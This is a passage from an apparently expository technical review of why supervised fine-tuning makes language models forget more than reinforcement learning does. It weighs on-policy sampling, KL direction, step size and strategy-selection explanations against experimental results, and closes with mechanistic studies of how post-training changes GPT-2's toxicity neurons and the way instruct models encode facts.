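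RL's frontier was nearly flat, so the models learned the new task and kept almost all of their old performance. SFT's frontier sloped down. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop on other tasks. With chemistry and tool use, old performance fell little at first but a lot as accuracy on the new task approached its highest levels. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smaller models, where SFT lowered scores on general benchmarks by four to eight points and RL barely changed them. Shenfeld and colleagues also found the gap in a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. They trained it to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

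Shenfeld and colleagues also found a difference inside the language models when they compared which random Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, a model trained with RL scored 0.94 and one trained with SFT to similar accuracy scored 0.56. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores, but SFT on chemistry still involved the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

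How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on where the training answers come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, than in Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training data, the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the models trained with RL. Some of the forgetting in *RL's Razor* may therefore be due to its use of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

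### A task with many right answers

Shenfeld and colleagues needed to repeat the training hundreds of times to learn what determines the amount of forgetting, so they built a toy version called ParityMNIST. The network was shown an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had to name any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network can spread its probability over those five in any proportions and still be right every time, much as a language model can solve a problem in many different words.

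They first trained a small network on 500 of these images and on 500 images from FashionMNIST, where the task is to name items of clothing. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing. RL rewarded the network for answering with any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

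Training can move two equally accurate networks very different distances from the original network. Suppose that any even label is correct for an even digit, and that the original network gives each even label 18% and each odd label 2%. After training, one network gives each even label 19.8% and each odd label 0.2%. Another gives 98% to the label 0, 0.25% to each other even label and 0.2% to each odd one. Both are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL divergence from the original network is 0.14 nats for the first and 3.0 for the second.

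When forgetting was plotted against this divergence, measured on the new task, RL and both kinds of SFT fell on a single curve, even though the two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The next table shows how well various measures predicted forgetting in the toy task. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

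| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of weight change (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of change in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also considered how few weights each method changed, but attributed that pattern to the number format used in training. In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Lambert quotes 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their measurements. They cite as support that the errors average out to zero, but this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, which corresponds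 to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line.

### Changing the answers, then the algorithm

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting could arise because longer or more aggressive training increases both. To test the link more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the best possible SFT labels for the toy task. For each image, these labels follow the distribution that is always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's. This "oracle distribution" is the original network's distribution conditioned on the right parity.

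In the toy task, SFT on labels drawn from the oracle caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off. The answers used for training therefore mattered more in this task than the choice between SFT and RL. Nobody can write down the oracle for a language model's answers to a real problem, but a program can sample from it by drawing answers from the base model and discarding the wrong ones.

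Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of bad ones. Either difference might explain the smaller divergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues separated them by training on the chemistry task with four objectives.

| Source of answers | Also trains on wrong answers | Trains on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Another model | SimPO | SFT |

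1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO is a preference method that widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect answer. Here both answers came from outside the model.

1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which used the model's own samples, also reached a given accuracy with much smaller KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data protects old abilities and that negative examples do not matter. The second conclusion has weaker support, because SimPO lowered the probability of another model's mistakes, which the trained model might never have made, whereas GRPO corrects mistakes that the model does make. The comparison also covers only one task and one model, and other researchers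 dispute the cause of the difference.

The result suggests a way to get the benefit without a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a copy of the model an example answer in its prompt and use that copy as the teacher. The model being trained sees only the question, generates its own answers, and learns from how the teacher scores them. This method gave higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT, with much less forgetting.

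### Does policy gradient find the nearest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why RL should stay close to its starting point. Their lemma states that discarding a policy's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that policy in reverse KL, which is the earlier result about the conditioned base model.

Their theorem extends this to training. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of p, the policy gradient is

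Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = p Σ q(y) ∇log π(y)

where q is the current policy conditioned on success. The right-hand side is p times the SFT gradient on answers drawn from q. RL can therefore be seen as a repeated cycle of two steps:

1. Filter the current policy's answers, keeping the correct ones, to get q.
2. Fit the policy to q by minimising KL(q ‖ π).

According to the theorem, even without a penalty, this cycle ends at the policy closest to π₀ in reverse KL among the always-correct policies that the model can represent. The theorem requires the set of representable policies to be convex, which means that a blend of any two policies in the set also belongs to it. The detailed proof uses a related condition, in which blending means multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Neural networks do not in general meet that condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so real training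 may end somewhere else.

Reinforcement learning can end at a policy other than the nearest successful one, even when the model can represent every policy. In the earlier example, the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.19 and a wrong one 0.51. The nearest policy that succeeds 99% of the time gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.61 and 0.38, and its reverse KL from the base model is 0.66 nats. Ordinary gradient ascent reached 0.84 and 0.15, with a reverse KL of 0.79 nats.

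The discrepancy comes from the second step of the cycle. The proof assumes that the policy fits q fully before the next round of filtering, but in practice policy gradient takes only one small step towards q before filtering again. The theorem allows imperfect fits if the errors add up to a finite total, but in this example success approaches 100% so slowly that the total grows without limit. Even a finite total would not be enough, because one bad early update could swap the proportions of the two correct answers. Later rounds would preserve the swap, since they start from the current policy and never refer back to π₀.

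Policy gradient does not find the solution nearest the base model here, but SFT can end up much farther away when someone else chooses the answers. For example, SFT on a dataset that always gave the rarer answer would end about 1.6 nats from the base model at the same success rate, twice as far as policy gradient.

The theorem also doesn't match the experiments, because it is about reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. Forward KL is infinite for any policy that gives the base model's wrong answers zero probability, so at the theorem's end point it cannot be used to tell a nearby solution from a distant one.

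Real networks never reach a probability of exactly zero, but forward KL is still very sensitive to small probabilities. If a base model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and training cuts this to 1% and then to 0.0001%, the second cut adds 0.91 nats to the forward KL, although the model's visible behaviour barely changes. For any fixed success rate, forward and reverse KL are both smallest when the correct answers keep their original proportions among themselves and the wrong answers do too. Reverse KL also predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL in the toy task, so the mismatch weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it.

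### Why a change on one task harms another

Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL divergence on prompts from the new task, yet use it to predict forgetting on old ones. They acknowledge that they don't know why this works, and suggest interference between representations or limits on the network's capacity as possible causes. In the toy network, updates that caused a larger shift on the digits were also more closely aligned with the direction that worsens performance on clothing. This links the damage to particular updates but doesn't explain why larger shifts on the digits align with that direction.

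A divergence measured on the old task has a clearer link to forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the change in a model's average reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the forward KL per token, averaged over old prompts and the old model's answers to them. With pass/fail rewards and answers of up to 500 tokens, a D of 0.0001 nats limits the loss to 16 percentage points. At 0.01 nats the formula gives more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

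The divergence on the new task can substitute for D only if the two tasks are similar enough. In Luo and Wang's experiments with models that take both images and text, RL on a series of varied tasks caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty on the current task did not reduce it. The single-task results in *RL's Razor* may therefore understate how much a model forgets during RL on a longer series of tasks.

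Even a large divergence on old tasks need not mean a large loss, because the formula gives only an upper limit. A model can word its answers very differently and still get them right. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, seem to have found such a case with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and science questions. When they ran RL after SFT, the resulting model diverged further from the original on the old tasks than the SFT model did, but it retained more of its old performance.

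## Competing explanations of why reinforcement learning forgets less

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers, scores each answer as a whole, often includes a KL penalty, and usually takes smaller steps. Researchers have proposed most of these differences as the reason RL forgets less, and recent experiments have begun to vary them one at a time.

### Training on the model's own samples

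The most common explanation is that RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. These answers are already fairly probable, so reinforcing one takes a small change. An answer from another source may require large changes at many tokens, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, those changes can damage its performance on unrelated tasks.

*Retaining by Doing* tests this on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on one task: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. SFT used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop across the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without GRPO's advantage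 estimates.

| Model and method | Instructions: gain, drop | Knowledge: gain, drop | Countdown: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
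| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most cases, so the advantage calculation is probably not what protects old skills. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. The main remaining explanation is that the model trains on answers it generates itself. The REINFORCE results on Countdown are weak evidence because the models learned much less than with GRPO, so they would be expected to forget less anyway. But GRPO produced the largest gains there and still caused no forgetting.

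The samples have to be fairly fresh. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the initial model made the model forget a lot. With new samples drawn at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting.

After SFT on correct MMLU answers sampled once from the initial model, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. SFT on its own answers also left it with a forward KL of 39.3 from the initial model, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. This is surprising because those answers are samples from the conditioned base model, the closest policy that always succeeds, so training on them should barely change the model. One likely reason is that each prompt had at most five sampled answers, and repeated training on them raises the probability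 of those particular wordings instead of matching the distribution they came from.

Training answers can also be close to the model even if it did not write them unaided. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) start from an expert's answer and repeatedly propose changes that preserve its content. They usually keep a change if it makes the answer more probable under the base model and reject it if it makes the answer less probable. They prove that the KL divergence between the answers and the base model never rises from one step to the next. On chemistry problems, plain SFT on the rewritten answers learned more and forgot less than SFT on the originals, and it also beat a method that trains on the model's own samples. This suggests that the results depend on how probable the answers are under the model, whoever wrote them. It also makes the failure of the one-time samples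 harder to explain, because the rewritten answers are a fixed dataset too.

### The direction of the KL divergence

SFT minimises forward KL from its data, while RL with a penalty minimises reverse KL to the tilted distribution. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reverse KL forgot less than forward KL when the model could represent two separate clusters of outputs, or modes. The usual intuition is that reverse KL should forget more, because it tends to settle on one mode and abandon the rest. The simulation's target consisted of two bell curves, an "old" one with 75% of the probability and a "new" one with 25%. A model with a single bell curve had to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and reverse KL lost slightly more of the overlap with the old mode than forward KL did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had two curves, training with reverse KL moved one to the new mode and left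 the other nearly intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out the mathematics of this picture. Suppose the model gives probability β to the old mode and 1 − β to the new one. If the modes do not overlap and the training data come only from the new one, the forward KL is

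KL(p_new ‖ q) = ln(1/(1 − β)) + KL(p_new ‖ q_new)

where q is the whole model and q_new is its version of the new mode. The first term is 1.39 nats at β = 0.75 and 0.69 at β = 0.5, and reaches zero only at β = 0. SFT on new data alone therefore drives the old mode's weight to zero, even if the model already represents both modes perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the same happens with overlapping Gaussian modes of equal shape.

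For RL they assume a target that gives the old mode a share α. The part of the reverse KL that depends on the weights is then

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

which is zero only at β = α, so the old mode keeps its share. Its shape also stays nearly fixed, because training on the new mode disturbs it only through the overlap between the two. That overlap is measured by e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. It is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6.

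But the two calculations use different targets. SFT's target is the new mode alone, while RL's is a mixture that already contains the old one. Forward KL is also lowest at β = α when the target is the mixture, and reverse KL is also lowest at β = 0 when the target is the new mode alone. In this model, the old mode is protected because the target includes it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show the same thing for replay, which mixes old examples into the training data. If a share λ of the SFT data comes from the old mode, the best β is λ.

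In real RL, the KL penalty adds the old behaviour to the target, yet GRPO forgot little even without the penalty. The two-mode analysis also describes outputs that compete for the same probability. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so making a proof more likely does not directly make an answer about history less likely. The analysis therefore explains how a model loses alternative answers to one prompt better than it explains how training on mathematics worsens answers about history.

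### Tokens on which the model is confident and the label disagrees

Another explanation attributes forgetting in SFT to a small share of the tokens in its data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by the probability the model gives to the label and by the entropy of its prediction, −Σ P(v) log P(v), which is low when one token has most of the probability. If the label has low probability and the entropy is high, the model has no strong prediction and could learn the label. If both are low, the model gives most of the probability to a different token. Diao and colleagues call this a confident conflict, and illustrate it with a model that predicts "ball" where the label is "truncated icosahedron".

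Such conflicts formed a large cluster in the SFT data but not in the model's own samples. They are rare in those samples almost by definition, since a model seldom samples a token it considers very unlikely. To test whether conflicts cause forgetting, Diao and colleagues computed the loss without the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting nearly disappeared.

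The full method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by a weight. The weight is the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens divided by 3.0, the highest value possible for 20 tokens. It is 1 if all 20 are equally likely, and about 0.03 if the model gives "ball" 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other 19.

They then trained three models on mathematics and measured the average change in score on three general benchmarks. Qwen3-4B lost 4.6 points with ordinary SFT and 1.0 with the weighted version. Qwen2.5-32B lost 3.2 and 1.1, and GLM4-9B lost 6.0 and 3.9. The weighted version's mathematics scores were within about a point of ordinary SFT's for all three models. Conflicts thus seem to account for most of the loss in the Qwen models but only about a third in GLM.

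In the proposed mechanism, conflicts produce very large gradients that overwrite general representations. But these gradients are not especially large at the model's output. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is the model's probability for that token, with 1 subtracted if the token is the label. In the example with "ball" at 99%, the gradient has a length of about 1.41, compared with 0.97 when all 20 tokens are equally likely. A conflict may do more damage because it keeps pushing in the same direction until it overcomes the strong preference, or because the same change in the output requires a larger change deeper in the network.

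The experiments compare versions of SFT, so they show that conflicts contribute to SFT's forgetting, but not how much of the gap between SFT and RL those conflicts explain. The weighting shrinks the total update, which could reduce forgetting by itself. It would also slow correction when the model is confidently wrong about a fact. RL has a similar weakness, because it cannot reinforce a correction that the model never samples.

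### Step size

To test whether the source of the samples matters by itself, researchers need to change only that. This is hard with SFT and RL but possible in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every next token. Either model can write the text, and training can compare their predictions with either direction of KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried all four combinations at two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights: 0.00001 and 0.00005.

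They distilled Llama models from 8 billion to 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and repeated the comparison with Qwen models. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. When they tested more closely spaced learning rates on Countdown, forgetting grew steadily with the rate, and training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's in nearly every comparison.

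The direction of KL mattered more for learning the new task. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. With forward KL, the lower learning rate therefore removed nearly all the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task almost unchanged.

Training on the student's own text had other benefits. Among students trained on Countdown with three numbers, those trained on their own text did better on a harder version with four, although the advantage did not reliably last through later RL. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while nearly all the others switched to Spanish. Training a student on its own text can therefore preserve existing behaviour even when it makes no difference to benchmark scores.

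But this was distillation, not RL against a reward. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the main tasks had short answers. The teachers came from the same model family as their students, so their text was probably closer to what the students would write than typical SFT data is. A teacher's probabilities are also a gentler target than single labels. If the teacher gives a token 60%, forward KL stops raising its probability once the student gives it 60%, while SFT on that token pushes it towards 100%.

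Step size probably explains part of the gap in published comparisons. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, for instance, describes RL at a learning rate of 0.000001 and SFT at fifty times that rate. But step size cannot be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods and still found that RL forgot less at equal gains. A low rate does not guarantee low forgetting either. The SFT runs on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *Retaining by Doing* used half of Piskorz and colleagues' lower rate and still lost up to 38.5 points, although rates are not strictly comparable between models of different sizes. A low rate can also limit how well a model learns the task. In Piskorz and colleagues' smaller models, a tenfold cut in the rate reduced forgetting from SFT on one-time samples, but accuracy on the new task stayed lower even after five times as many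 passes through the data.

Directly limiting how much each step changes the model's outputs can also reduce forgetting. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary SFT model. They then return to the base model and repeatedly train it towards a mixture of its current predictions and the SFT model's. If the SFT model has weight *a* in the mixture, the forward KL from the mixture to the current model is at most *a* times the forward KL from the SFT model to the current model. On two of their tasks, this method cut the loss of other abilities from more than 53% to less than 5%, without training on any samples from the model.

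The convergence proof shows that perfect training would end at the same SFT model, so it does not explain this success. With a = 0.1, ten rounds would already move the predictions on the training prompts 65% of the way to the SFT model's. The benefit must come either from stopping before the model reaches that point or from how the more gradual path changes predictions on prompts outside the training data.

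### When the model's own samples are not enough

If on-policy data alone explained why RL forgets less, self-distillation should forget as little as RL, because the student also trains on its own answers. Its teacher is a copy of the model that has seen a solution. The version that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested did forget much less than SFT. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared another version with GRPO and got less encouraging results.

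Training on mathematics by self-distillation with a fixed teacher raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. But self-distillation also lowered accuracy on the science questions in GPQA by about four points and on logic puzzles by seven, while GRPO left both almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues then trained the models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. By the end, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version whose teacher moved towards the student at every step collapsed after the third task at the fastest update rate tested. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category.

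Self-distillation also learned faster at first, which may explain some of its drift but cannot explain why the tool-use score ended far below where it started.

Wang and colleagues attribute the extra drift to the training target. GRPO rewards any correct answer, while a teacher that has seen a solution may favor one method or wording over other correct ones. They prove that a policy matching the teacher is at least as far from the base model, in reverse KL, as the closest policy with the same success rate. The excess is the sum over tokens of the KL divergence between the two policies' predictions, averaged over answers generated by the teacher-matching policy. If a base model has 25 equally likely correct answers and the teacher nearly always gives one of them, the excess is close to ln 25, or 3.2 nats. The teacher still sets the training target when the answers are sampled from the student,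 because sampling only changes where the student is corrected.

The size of the drift does not determine how much a model forgets, either. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) describes experiments on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mild SFT on school mathematics raised its score from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no forgetting. Deliberately harsh SFT lowered the mathematics score to 42.0% and left the model with 83% of its original performance on two other benchmarks. Nie then used this damaged model as the teacher for a student model, which wrote the beginnings of answers and was trained on the teacher's continuations. The student did better than its teacher on all three benchmarks and kept 95% of its original performance on the two besides mathematics. Yet by Nie's measure, the student's text had drifted almost exactly as far from the original model's as the teacher's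 had (0.01092 against 0.01093).

That measure compares word features of the generated text, so it could miss changes that KL would detect, and the study covers only one small model. But lower KL doesn't always mean less forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Qwen 1.5B trained on MMLU had a forward KL of 3.0 after SFT on samples it had generated once and 9.2 after SFT on another model's answers, yet it forgot slightly more after training on its own samples (14.0 points against 11.9).

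### When reinforcement learning does forget

RL can cause forgetting too, and how far it moves the model may matter less than which ways of solving problems the model stops using. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers a theory of this in which the model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Prompts share features, so a change in strategy on one prompt carries over to others in proportion to their similarity. If RL multiplies the odds of algebra over search by 100 on a training prompt, it multiplies them by the square root of 100, or 10, on a prompt with a similarity of 0.5.

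The main theorem describes where this process ends when the KL penalty is vanishingly small but not zero. A strategy's score on a new prompt is the sum of that prompt's similarities to the training prompts on which the strategy works. Only the strategies with the highest score remain, in the same relative proportions as in the base model's responses to the new prompt. Performance on that prompt rises or falls depending on whether the remaining strategies work there.

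Suppose the base model approaches a new kind of question with algebra 50% of the time, search 30% and direct recall 20%. RL then trains it on mathematics problems that algebra and search always solve and recall never solves. After training, the model uses algebra 62.5% of the time and search 37.5%. The table shows the chance that it picks a strategy that works, depending on what the new question requires. The last column shows the chance if the model is instead trained with SFT on the same problems, using demonstrations that always use algebra.

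| The new question requires | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Search or recall | 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Recall | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Algebra | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |

RL keeps every strategy that works on all the training problems, while SFT keeps only the demonstrated ones, so SFT usually forgets more. But RL still eliminates recall, even though training never penalised it on the questions that need it. The limit also eliminates strategies more readily than real training does. If algebra solved all of 100 equally similar training problems and search solved 99, search would disappear completely. The proof also assumes that prompt features stay fixed and that training prompts share no features.

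To see how RL affects other tasks, the researchers ran GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems with Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen: before, RL, SFT | Gemma: before, RL, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5, 87.4, 87.7 | 80.9, 82.9, 80.3 |
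| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3, 66.1, 61.8 | 69.3, 65.0, 49.6 |
| Calling tools (ToolUse) | 30.9, 22.7, 4.1 | 43.3, 52.6, 9.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8, 53.6, 1.6 | 52.3, 78.6, 1.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2, 59.6, 22.0 | 69.3, 68.1, 23.9 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8, 29.1, 0.0 | 61.2, 60.2, 0.0 |

The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at calling tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. This fits the theory, in which the result depends on the base model's preferences as well as on the two tasks. Some of the losses clearly come from the form of the answer. HaluEval answers must be yes or no, so guessing would score about half, and a score of zero after SFT means the model no longer answered in the required form.

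One of Qwen's failures on ToolUse shows how a model can lose points after RL without losing knowledge. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original model made one correct tool call and stopped. After RL, it made the same call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the checker marked the response wrong.

More direct evidence about strategies comes from 240 mathematics, science and programming questions, which Qwen answered 16 times each before RL and 16 times each after. Language models grouped the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory suggests. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method absent from the 16 earlier answers. Those methods need not be new to the model, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

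The theory also explains how RL can raise pass@1 and either raise or lower pass@k at large k. The change in pass@k depends most on problems that the base model solves about once in k attempts. RL raises pass@k if it favours the rare strategies that solve these problems, and lowers it if it suppresses them. For example, suppose RL eliminates every working strategy on 10% of problems, and the base model's success rate is below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of all problems. If both models carry out any working strategy without error, the base model's pass@1,024 must be more than five points higher than the RL model's.

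After RL on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1,024 fell from 90% to 83% on the 2024 AIME but rose from 77% to 83% on the 2025 AIME. Each was a net change of two problems out of 30, and three of the four problems involved had at most three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The rise from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, was more substantial.

Success rates on some individual problems changed much more. In one programming problem, the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Before RL, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of the correct programs sorted the list first. After RL on mathematics and programming, it failed all 1,024 times because every program was too slow. The same training raised the number of successes on another problem from 0 to 74, and average pass@1 on that benchmark rose from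 19.7% to 31.6%. RL can therefore suppress a useful method even in a subject the model is trained on, and the average score may not show this.

The theory remains hard to test because the researchers did not measure the similarities that determine which strategies survive, so they could not predict which benchmark scores would fall. The examples fit the theory, but other kinds of interference between tasks could produce the same results.

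### Which explanations are compatible

Several of these explanations describe parts of the same process. A model that trains on its own recent samples rarely sees text that conflicts with its confident predictions, so each update reverses fewer of them. A low learning rate limits the damage from the conflicts that remain. This would reconcile the findings of Piskorz and colleagues with those of *Retaining by Doing*. When a teacher from the same model family supplies full probabilities, even text the teacher wrote may be close enough to the student's own that the learning rate matters more than the source of the text. The source can matter a great deal when SFT uses single labels from an unrelated or much stronger model.

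The evidence does not support the stronger claim that on-policy sampling is what prevents forgetting. Self-distillation used the model's own samples and still collapsed, so on-policy sampling is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since mild SFT, rewritten expert answers and small steps towards an SFT model all preserved most old abilities. The evidence is weakest for the direction of KL as a separate cause. It made little difference to forgetting in distillation, and its apparent advantage in the Gaussian model comes from giving RL a target that contains the old behaviour.

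The theory of strategies is compatible with these other explanations. Step size, conflicts and the source of the samples affect how much a model changes, while the strategies that survive determine which tasks the change harms. This could explain why two models that have drifted equally far can forget different amounts.

No experiment has yet separated these causes in RL itself. Doing so would require the design that Piskorz and colleagues used, with a reward in place of the teacher. The experiment would train copies of the same model at the same learning rates, some on the model's own answers and others on answers from elsewhere, and compare how much they forget at equal gains on the new task.

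## What stays and what changes inside the network

Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's internal activity whether training removed an ability or only overrode it. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final version. Researchers can record hidden states before and after post-training, compare them, and edit them to see how the output changes.

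### Toxic text in GPT-2

An early experiment of this kind found an override. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, less toxic. The training data paired harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

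Each layer of the network contains a block of neurons whose combined output is

Σ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the hidden state, and kᵢ and vᵢ are neuron i's weights. The function g stays close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones, so kᵢ determines when the neuron is active and vᵢ determines what it adds to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched GPT-2 for the vᵢ whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Several of these raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's hidden state lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

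DPO barely changed these toxic vectors. It made tiny changes to weights throughout the network, which together shifted the hidden state so that the toxic neurons were less active. When Lee and colleagues multiplied kᵢ by ten for seven of those neurons, the trained model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before DPO, and its predictions of ordinary text got no worse.

DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic vectors, much as a "no comment" model might still retrieve "Paris" and then override it. But the last experiment does not exactly reverse the bypass. Multiplying kᵢ by ten doesn't change the sign of x · kᵢ, so the neuron is active for the same hidden states as before, but at least ten times as strongly. The same edit might also have made the original GPT-2 more toxic. The experiment therefore shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but not how much of the improvement came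 from bypassing them.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Later work on larger models also found old structure intact, but with new structure alongside it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their instruct versions, which are trained to follow instructions. They used causal tracing to find where a model processes facts. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the hidden state at every layer and token. Then they gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced a single hidden state with the one recorded at the same layer and token for the Paris statement. If this made the model much more likely to judge the false statement true, that hidden state carried information that decided the answer.

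Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the information is. It was concentrated at the tokens for the city and the country and at the last token of the prompt. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version had a correlation above 0.98 on each of seven sets of statements.

That figure makes the models look more alike than the test can establish. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so places with little effect in both models automatically count as equal. They also averaged each map over up to several hundred pairs of statements, so it shows where a model handles a type of fact and would hardly change if the model forgot a few individual facts.

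Copying hidden states from one model into the other is a stricter test, because the receiving model has to use them. Hidden states from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training evidently preserved the model's ability to use the old encodings while adding new ones that the base model could not use.

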